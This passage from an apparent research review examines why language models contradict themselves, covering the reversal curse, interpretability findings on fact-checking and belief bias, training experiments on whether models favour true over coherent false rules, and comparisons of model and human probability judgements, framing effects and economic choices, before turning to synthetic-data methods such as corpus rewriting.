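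Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the internal activity of the models that had succeeded. If a single stored fact served both directions, this activity should look similar whichever way the question ran, but it did not. In the models trained with blanked copies, a simple classifier could not tell apart the step from a fact to its reversal and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored each direction separately, although their classifier could detect only simple, linear connections.

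Separate entries would make contradictions easier to create, because later training could correct one entry and miss the other. The model would then give the new answer when asked about the fact in one direction and the old answer when asked in the other. Nobody has shown how often this happens in commercial models.

Known remedies do not remove this problem. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that they all work by showing the model facts in both directions. For example, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They note that training on even trillions of tokens of ordinary text does not solve the problem, because a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. A large model has probably read a famous fact in both orders,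 but it may have read an obscure fact in only one.

Reasoning before answering can help when other facts point to the answer. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) points out that the celebrity test offers no such clues, because the only way to get the name is to invert the fact itself. A model could still list the names it knows and recall what each person did, but this takes a lot of text and works only if the list includes the right name.

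### Recalling a fact and checking a claim

A model may also check a claim without first recalling the fact that would settle it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions about the colour of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red.

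The researchers traced the model's answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group responds when the colour and the object fit together, as with a yellow banana, and sends a signal that leads to "Yes", while the other responds when they clash, as with a red banana, and sends one that leads to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

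Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by weakening the "yellow" signal that the heads received and adding a "red" one. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", though the prompt still contained "yellow".

The same heads also seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The model apparently used the fact that 18 and 23 are five apart, and here too there was no clear sign that it calculated the total first. People take similar shortcuts when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 at a glance.

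If a model has one mechanism for producing answers and another for checking them, the two could give conflicting results. This might explain why models sometimes write a correct proof and then reject it in a separate session. But Kamath and colleagues were not looking for contradictions, and the model's answers in these examples were right. They call their conclusion preliminary, and it rests on a few prompts and one model that is now old.

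Press accounts went further. In MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue, Will Douglas Heaven writes that one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the fact that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* adds that these mechanisms are not connected, but the experiment does not show this. The checking heads respond to the model's internal representations of "banana" and "yellow", and the mechanism that recalls a banana's colour may well use the same representations.

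Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Heaven that a model that gives contradictory answers is drawing on different parts of itself, so it is not really being inconsistent. He compared it to a book that says on page five that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. He said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because it is a book. He also questioned whether developers can count on a model to behave the same way in similar situations, since that assumes the model has something like a person's mental coherence.

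The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a settled opinion lies behind every answer, and it suits a model that learned from many authors. But whether two answers are inconsistent depends on their content, not on how many mechanisms produced them. Models are also far more orderly than a random collection of pages. For example, the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely produced preference loops. Unlike a book, a model has something in its weights that makes separate answers fit together most of the time.

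### Confusing what follows with what is true

Some contradictions concern logic itself. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, even if all of them are false. Take two arguments:

- All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are canines.
- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

Both arguments have the same form, and both are valid if labradors and canines exist. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second is therefore inconsistent about validity. Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias, or a content effect.

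*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) found this bias in ten open models, using 1,280 arguments. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly.

| Argument | Conclusion | Right without written reasoning (%) | Right with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.6 |
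| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |

When the model answered without written reasoning, a false conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39 points, and a true conclusion lowered its accuracy on invalid ones by 31. The content effect, which is the average of these two drops, was about 35 points. It fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned first. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1.

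The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity when it was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average when it was about to answer "invalid". The difference is a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing in a particular direction. They computed a second arrow in the same way for judgements that a statement was true or false.

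The two arrows pointed in similar directions. In the two models the researchers analysed most closely, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Arrows for unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, had similarities close to 0.

The overlap affects the model's answers. Adding the truth arrow to a model's activity while it judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. Bertolazzi and colleagues also added the difference between the model's average activity on the two tasks to push it toward judging validity alone. This cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 without lowering its accuracy.

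The overlap between the arrows does not fully explain the bias. Written-out reasoning greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the overlap. The model may reach the right answer in its reasoning before the overlap can bias it much, though the study did not test this.

The study also did not test why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that training text contains few valid arguments with false premises. People usually argue from premises they believe, so most valid arguments in the text also have true conclusions, and training on them does little to teach a model to distinguish validity from truth.

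### Whether training favours the truth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that training on enough text might remove contradictions by itself, in which case none of these causes would matter much. His reason is that truths support each other in a "web of truth", so a model could use the connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. For instance, the claim that Curie died in 1944 contradicts her obituaries from 1934 and every good biography. The idea is most plausible for facts like these, and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that truths about ethics fit together in the same way.

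Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The errors were random in one version of the text and coherent in another, where all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule.

The obvious test, checking whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a random error could take any of ten forms. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong might give the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent. The correct answer would be more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers equal probability overall.

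Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that simply matches the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many forms the errors can take. Only a score above 50 percent is evidence that training favours the correct answer.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer 59.0 percent of the probability. The one-against-one comparison, which the correct answer won 87.4 percent of the time, greatly exaggerated the model's preference. Smaller models showed no preference on this text, but they are hard to judge because they assign probability to answers that never appeared in training. On a related text with no errors, the smallest of the four models gave the correct answer only 64.1 percent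 of the probability, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent.

The correct answer gained no advantage over a coherent false rule. Its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent, depending on model size. The share fell below 50 percent mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the 86-million-weight model's share was 49.3 percent.

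When errors were coherent, the models' preferences depended on how common the errors were. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and when 80 percent did, they preferred it in 90 percent. In Betz and Richardson's work with simulated authors, models also roughly followed the majority.

A model that gives two incompatible rules equal probability will also contradict itself. If it answered ten problems separately and chose between the rules at random each time, the chance that it would use each rule at least once is more than 99 percent.

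### The withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for correct answers by compression. A model can store thousands of correct solutions compactly by learning the rule behind them, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule takes about as much space to store as the true one, so this explanation predicts that it will persist and that more complicated false rules will do worse.

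Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave the correct answer. In the first, each problem's error came from one of several false rules, picked at random. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the correct answer beat a single wrong answer in 79 percent of comparisons, up from 47 percent. But its share of the probability stayed at 48 percent, so the model had only divided the same amount of probability between two wrong answers.

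The second experiment used a single false rule that required the model to memorise a table of numbers. Lengthening the table from one entry to 64 raised the correct answer's share from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when Krestnikov counted only the wrong answer in the training text. It lowered the share slightly, to 51.3 percent, when Krestnikov counted every wrong answer the table could produce. Krestnikov withdrew the claim to have shown that compression causes the preference.

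The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding. Although it is a single, consistent false rule, the correct answer had a 55.6 percent share against it. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why this should matter.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. The models were larger, with up to 3.08 billion weights, and were tested on problems that did not appear in training. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error.

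| How the training text chose its errors | Correct answer's share, 418 million weights (%) | 1.12 billion (%) | 3.08 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| By a digit in the problem | 44.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |

The correct answer's share fell below 50 percent only when the model could learn which error to expect. Even then, in a model with 474 million weights, the correct answer was almost twice as likely as the error the digit indicated. The lower share might mean that the model had moved toward the false system, or only that it had become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov's saved data are not enough to tell which.

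The preference against random errors hardly changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights, so nothing in this range suggests that size alone would solve the problem. Krestnikov makes no claims about the best commercial models, which are far larger, learn from much more varied text, and go through post-training that usually scores answers one at a time.

The experiment is also a weak test of a web of truth, because its problems are largely unconnected. A false rule for multiplication never has to agree with a shop receipt or the area of a field. One variant added chained checks to the solutions, and the correct answer then won more often against a coherent false rule. Krestnikov did not measure its share in that variant, so how much of the improvement was real is uncertain.

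More connections might not be enough to make a model prefer the truth. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a fixed set of substitutions, such as "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. Text with its names swapped consistently can be almost as well connected as the original, so its internal connections do little to mark it as false. The true version would have an advantage only if it also fitted better with the rest of the training text, and models of this size may be too small to pick up that difference.

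## Humans and language models tested on the same tasks

A model that breaks a rule of probability in a fifth of its answers may still do better than most people. Psychologists and economists have measured human inconsistency for decades, and researchers can now give models the same tasks. Some studies test a matched group of people alongside the models. Others rely on published human results, which makes the comparison less exact.

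### Judging probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda in terms that fit the stereotype of a feminist, then asked people how likely several statements about her were. People tended to think she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, violates the rule that P(A and B) is never greater than P(A) or P(B). A single fallacy is rating "A and B" as more probable than one of the two, and a double fallacy is rating it as more probable than each of them. People also commit the disjunction fallacy, which is rating "A or B" as less probable than one of the two alone.

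One family of theories holds that people have coherent underlying beliefs but report them inaccurately. Someone judging the chance of rain might recall a few past days and count the wet ones. According to the noise account, people sometimes miscount, which tends to push low estimates up and high estimates down. According to a sampling account called the Bayesian sampler, people count correctly but treat a handful of memories as weak evidence, so they move the estimate toward 50 percent. If p is the underlying probability, N the number of memories and β the strength of the pull, the average judgement is

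(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, this is like adding one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day to the count. The theory also assumes that people recall fewer examples when an event is complicated. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 10 percent for A and 8 percent for "A and B". Someone who draws on 18 memories for A and 8 for "A and B" will, on average, estimate 14 percent for A and 16.4 percent for "A and B", committing the conjunction fallacy despite having coherent beliefs.

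*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports human-like errors in four older models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2). The models judged probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. Their answers were then combined into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B). The sampling account predicts that this sum will be above zero on average, because it adds two judgements and subtracts only one, so the pull toward 50 percent doesn't cancel out. It also predicts a result about twice as large for sums with two more added terms than subtracted ones, and close to zero for sums with equal numbers of each. People's answers follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models, although the larger models deviated less from zero.

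Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the cause might be learning to predict the next token, which can resemble Bayesian inference. GPT-5 also learned to predict tokens, but its errors look different. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared the model with 553 Americans who had answered questions shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time with one participant's age, gender, education and home state. They also told it to give its first impressions and to answer as if nobody yet knew the result.

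| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements with a fallacy (%) | 58.5 | 18.8 |
| Share of those that were double (%) | 37.0 | 0.5 |
| Disjunction judgements with a fallacy (%) | 57.5 | 18.7 |
| Share of those that were double (%) | 39.9 | 0.5 |
| Average error when two opposite outcomes should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when four combined outcomes should sum to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

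The four combined outcomes in the last row are the possible results in two states. Someone who answered 50 percent to all four would give a total of 2, an error of 1. The average person's error was larger than that, so a pull toward 50 percent cannot fully explain it. GPT-5's error was low even though its answers clearly favored one candidate in each state, with Donald Trump about 82 percentage points ahead in Missouri and Biden about 39 points ahead in Michigan.

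Many of GPT-5's remaining fallacies may be trivial. It gave Trump a much higher chance of winning Missouri than Ohio, so its estimate for winning both states should have been only slightly lower than its estimate for winning Ohio. An error of one or two percentage points was therefore enough to produce a fallacy, and most of GPT-5's violations were small.

GPT-5 runs with more severe conjunction fallacies also had more severe disjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues liken this to an early "quantum" model of human judgement, in which people consider the likelier event first and then judge the other in light of it. That model allows single fallacies but not double ones, and it predicts that conjunction and disjunction fallacies occur together.

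A simpler explanation, which the study did not test, is that GPT-5's ratings follow the probability rule P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). If it rated A at 60 percent, B at 80 percent and "A and B" at 63 percent, which is at least three points too high, it would have to rate "A or B" at 77 percent, three points below B. Every conjunction fallacy would then produce a disjunction fallacy of the same size, and the two rates would be equal, as they almost were.

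GPT-5's near-perfect complementary probabilities are partly due to the format. The six questions about single states came first, and every prompt included the seven most recent questions and answers. When GPT-5 had to give Trump's chances in Ohio, the prompt often contained the figure it had just given for Biden, which it could subtract from 100%. People had answered the same six questions in one block and still made large errors, so the comparison is fair to them. But the result does not show that GPT-5 would give complementary answers in separate sessions, where the earlier reasoning model o1-mini failed to do so more than half the time.

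When Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the task with 100 of the profiles and the 2028 election, GPT-5's conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9 percent and its disjunction fallacies to 14.7 percent. The fact that GPT-5 probably knew who had won in 2020 therefore cannot account for its low error rates.

### Believable conclusions

People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard demonstrated this belief bias in 1983 by asking people whether conclusions followed from their premises.

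| Argument | Conclusion | People who accepted it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 89 |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 56 |
| Invalid | Believable | 71 |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 10 |

An unbelievable conclusion lowered people's accuracy on valid arguments by 33 points, and a believable one lowered their accuracy on invalid arguments by 61 points, an average bias of 47 points. By the same measure, Qwen2.5-32B had a bias of about 35 points when it answered without written reasoning. The arguments were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model answering this way can be nearly as biased as people.

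In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 arguments adapted from studies of people. Their bias score is a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. They conflict, for example, in "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines", where the conclusion is true but does not follow. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column gives the share of valid arguments each model accepted.

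| Model | Right when logic and belief agree (%) | Right when they conflict (%) | Bias score | Valid arguments accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 | 99.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | +0.8 | 99.0 |
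| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | 93.1 |

Llama 3.2 3B's score of +46.9 matches the human figure, but probably for a different reason. The model rejected most arguments, including five out of six valid ones. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score about +52, because rejection is the right answer to 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree but only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which pushed its score below zero.

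Half of the problems also used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these problems as unbelievable, though a statement about blargs is neither believable nor unbelievable. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that those models reason as people do. The low scores are more informative, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B judged almost every argument correctly, including those that conflicted with common knowledge, which people in the 1983 experiments often misjudged.

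### Spending a budget

Economists give people a budget, change the prices and check their choices against Afriat's condition, which rules out choices that reveal conflicting preferences. Most people violate the condition at least slightly if they make enough choices, so economists also measure how serious the violations are.

Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes.

| | Meat price | Tomato price | Bundle chosen | Cost of the other round's bundle |
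|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 meat, 35 tomatoes | 95 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 1 | 35 meat, 30 tomatoes | 95 |

In each round, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and kept five points, so the choices reveal a preference for each bundle over the other. The usual measure of this conflict is the critical cost efficiency index, on which 1 means no conflict. The score here is 0.95, because the conflict disappears if savings of up to 5 percent don't count.

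Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and to 347 Americans. Each set of 25 choices involved one kind of trade-off: between two risky investments, between money now and money in a month, between money for oneself and money for a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. The table shows the average scores.

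| Decision | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prices reworded | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than people in the original version of the task. But its scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or offered 11 bundles to choose from, though neither change affected what a bundle cost. People's scores also fell, but by less, so the model's advantage depended on how the researchers presented the question.

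The model may also have applied one rule to every decision. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight it gave to each of the two goods. The weight was always close to half, including 0.501 for meat against tomatoes and 0.512 for its own payment against a stranger's, whereas people gave their own payment a weight of 0.735. The model's estimated willingness to trade one good for the other was also similar in all four settings. Using one rule throughout would make its choices very consistent even if it had no real preference about meat or money.

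### Choosing between gambles

A stricter test is whether people and models choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices based on three pairs of gambles. They presented each pair both as possible gains and as possible losses.

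| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. No leading model closely resembled people, and the nearest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with their choices.

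Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model after ordinary instruction training, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models toward the option with the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed this shift in conversational models.

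Ge and colleagues also showed each gamble as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds. Every leading model then agreed less with the payoff maximiser, and the conversational models changed most. People agreed with it more when they saw past payoffs.

People can be rational even if their choices correlate poorly with the payoff maximiser's. Many would take a certain $3,500 over an 80 percent chance of $5,000, and they can do so consistently. For example, someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money received would value the certain sum at 59.2 and the gamble at 0.8 × 70.7, or 56.6. The first pair of options differs by 36 cents, which few people would bother to calculate. Ge and colleagues think they found little agreement because they picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the maximiser. The test shows that reasoning models maximise expected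 payoff, which is one of many coherent ways to choose.

Conversational models often changed their choices when the options appeared in a different order or when gains became losses. The human group did this much less often, and its results were closer to those of the reasoning models. However, the gain and loss versions offered different outcomes, rather than the same outcome described differently. The consistency measure rewards swapping options when gains become losses, as a payoff maximiser does. A cautious person might take a certain gain of $3,500 and also accept a certain loss of $3,500 to avoid a likely loss of $5,000. These choices are compatible, but they would get the lowest possible score.

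### The same outcome described as a gain or a loss

Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of wording alone, most famously with a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the results were described as lives saved, 72 percent of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 percent chose the certain option when the same results were described as deaths. Psychologists call this shift in preference a framing effect.

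For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four similar problems about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The six models answered each problem twice, once worded as gains and once as losses, without reasoning first. In some runs, they could read up to four short cards about the costs, risks and other features of the options. The framing gap is how much more often a model chose the safe option when the wording described gains than when it described losses.

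| Model | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Most gaps were smaller with cards, but this does not prove that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most cards counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that had favored it a separate reason to choose the safe option.

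In the same study, 198 students could also open up to four cards. When they had opened none or one, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time for gains and 49 percent for losses, a gap of about 19 points. When they had opened more than one card, there was no clear gap. Across all their decisions, the shares were 67 and 56 percent, a gap of 11 points.

Each student saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, always in that order. The topics or the students' tiredness could therefore have caused part of their gap, so Chandramouli and Gernand do not compare its size directly with the models'. Without cards, however, four of the six models had larger gaps than the classic human gap of 50 points, so models that answer directly can be at least as sensitive to wording as people.

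### Whether longer reasoning removes bias

Many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If a model's written reasoning worked like human deliberation, reasoning models should be less biased than conversational ones. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using seven models and 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases. The study had no human participants, but it used the usual human bias as the reference for scoring.

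One of the six is anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward an irrelevant number. In one experiment, legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.81 months.

Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias, and the model answered both on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Kraishan measured how far the average answer moved between the two versions as a share of the scale's length. For example, if the bias raises people's answers on an 11-point scale, a move from 5 to 7 would score +0.2, and a move from 5 to 3 would score −0.2.

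Reasoning models were no less biased than the versions without reasoning. Their answers moved 0.031 further on average, ignoring direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The increase could be due to chance, but any reduction in bias on these scenarios was probably small. Writing more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either, although the range of lengths was limited. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether its allowance was 1,024 tokens or 8,192.

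Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the human direction, with an average score of +0.163. The framing score was −0.336, meaning that the wording shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Scores for the other four biases were also negative, though not reliably so with five scenarios each. A test designed to detect only human biases could miss the substantial effect of framing on these models.

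Ge and colleagues had found reasoning models much more consistent than conversational ones, and both studies included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The results probably differ because of the tasks. The gambles stated every payoff and probability, so a model could calculate which option was worth more, whereas the business scenarios required judgement rather than calculation. In tests of contradiction, too, reasoning helped mainly when the prompt contained everything needed to work out a single right answer.

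### Values and legal rules

People and models can be inconsistent when they answer questions about values, even though these questions have no correct answer. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, asked several models, including GPT-4o, about more than 300 topics. They varied the wording, language and answer format, and asked related questions on the same topic. The models, which are now old, were fairly consistent overall but less so on controversial subjects. Post-trained models were more consistent on some topics, such as women's rights, than on others, such as euthanasia. The 165 people in the study were similarly uneven across topics.

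Legal decisions are different because the law often determines the answer. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-5 with data from 61 federal judges. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges' departures from the rule may reflect discretion rather than error. A judge who sets a rule aside to avoid an unjust result scores lower in this comparison, just like one who misreads the rule. Discretion can be consistent if the judge makes the same exception whenever the same circumstances arise. To find out whether judges do this, researchers would need to see how each one decides a series of related cases.

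### Familiar questions

Many of these tasks have been in textbooks for decades, so a model's training data may include the correct answers. The Linda problem, for example, appears in many explanations of the conjunction fallacy.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of generating text. Jev answered an established version of the conjunction problem correctly in all 500 attempts. On a version written for the study, with a different description and occupation, it was wrong in all 500 attempts, usually with high confidence.

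Two questions are not enough to show how well a model understands a rule, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more. Jev answered these incorrectly 54 percent of the time. It was right every time on eleven of the questions and wrong every time on nine. On two questions, its accuracy went from 0 to 100 percent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer choices.

Jev's performance varied so much among the new questions that it may have passed the original problem by luck rather than by memorising it. The results still show that success on a famous question is poor evidence of a general ability, but they come from a specialised model and may not apply to conversational or reasoning models.

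Some of Jev's biases also showed clearly in its probabilities but barely in its choices. In a version of the disease problem, the average probability it gave to the risky option was about 34 percentage points higher when the wording described losses than when it described gains. Yet it chose the certain option 97 percent of the time under the loss wording and every time under the gain wording. The shift in probability would matter to a company whose software acts on Jev's answer only when the probability is high enough.

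Familiarity with a problem can also make a model more sensitive to framing. With cards available, framing barely affected GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o except in the problem that closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's, which stated that "400 people will die for certain". Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have been repeating a familiar pattern or reacting to the mention of deaths. In either case, the textbook problem would be a misleading guide to how these models respond to other risks.

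### Individuals, groups and repeated runs

A group's answers can look more consistent than those of its members. Suppose 100 people choose between options A and B, then choose again with the options in reverse order. If 30 people switch from A to B and 30 others switch from B to A, the share choosing A stays the same, so order appears to have no effect on the group even though 60 people changed their answers.

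Ge and colleagues found that people resist changes of order and framing better than conversational models do, but they treated all 360 people as one group and compared its choices with ten runs of each model. A group that split evenly on every question would get a perfect score for resisting both order and framing. When the researchers fitted a standard theory of choice to the data, people's choices among stated losses came out as close to random, so their apparent resistance to framing may partly reflect a lack of any pattern. Measuring how consistent individuals are would require repeated answers from the same people.

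Groups can also look less consistent than their members. The 61 judges could split almost evenly on a question of law without any of them contradicting an earlier decision. The judges' 52 percent therefore measures agreement with the rule across the group, not how often an individual judge is inconsistent.

Two of the comparisons avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues scored each person on their own 25 choices, and Imannezhad and colleagues counted the fallacies in each person's answers. In both studies, individual people were less consistent than the model on the original task.

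The profiles in GPT-5's instructions had little effect on how often it committed fallacies, so its 553 runs resemble one participant taking the test 553 times rather than 553 people taking it once. The runs give a precise average for GPT-5, but their number does not make the result more likely to hold for other models.

Unlike a model, a person cannot take a test hundreds of times with no memory of the previous attempts. Zhu and Griffiths nevertheless cite experiments in which the same person gave different probabilities for the same event on different occasions. Averaging a model's runs removes this kind of variation, which remains in the human data when each person answers only once. At the higher temperature settings, Poddar and colleagues took a majority vote of up to ten answers to each question, which can hide occasional mistakes. Most users ask a question once, so they will see errors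 that the vote removed.

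## Using synthetic data to reduce contradictions

Some contradictions probably begin in the training text, where authors disagree and many facts appear in only one direction. Developers could try to reduce these contradictions with synthetic data, which is training text that a model or program writes or rewrites. They can correct the existing text, add the consequences of facts it already states, or design new text to be consistent. The last two rows of the table are both examples of the third approach.

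| Method | What goes in | What a model or program writes | What the filter removes | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the corpus | Web pages, books and other existing text | A corrected version of each page | Claims that the model considers false | The corrected text |
| Adding consequences | A statement | Statements that follow from it or contradict it | Combinations of "true" and "false" labels that conflict | The statements labelled true |
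| Designing an artificial language | The rules of the language | Texts that obey the rules | Nothing, since the texts already obey the rules | Those texts, then its own writing |
| Designing documents around one fact | A description of a world where the fact is true | Articles, papers and textbooks from that world | Faults that a final critique finds | The documents mixed with ordinary web pages |

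### Rewriting the existing corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". Ngo (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* that xAI would then retrain Grok on the corrected version, because Musk thought models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage".

Musk later described the method on a podcast, according to Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*. Grok would read a page, such as a Wikipedia article, and work out what was true, partly true, false or missing. It would then rewrite the page to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add the missing context.

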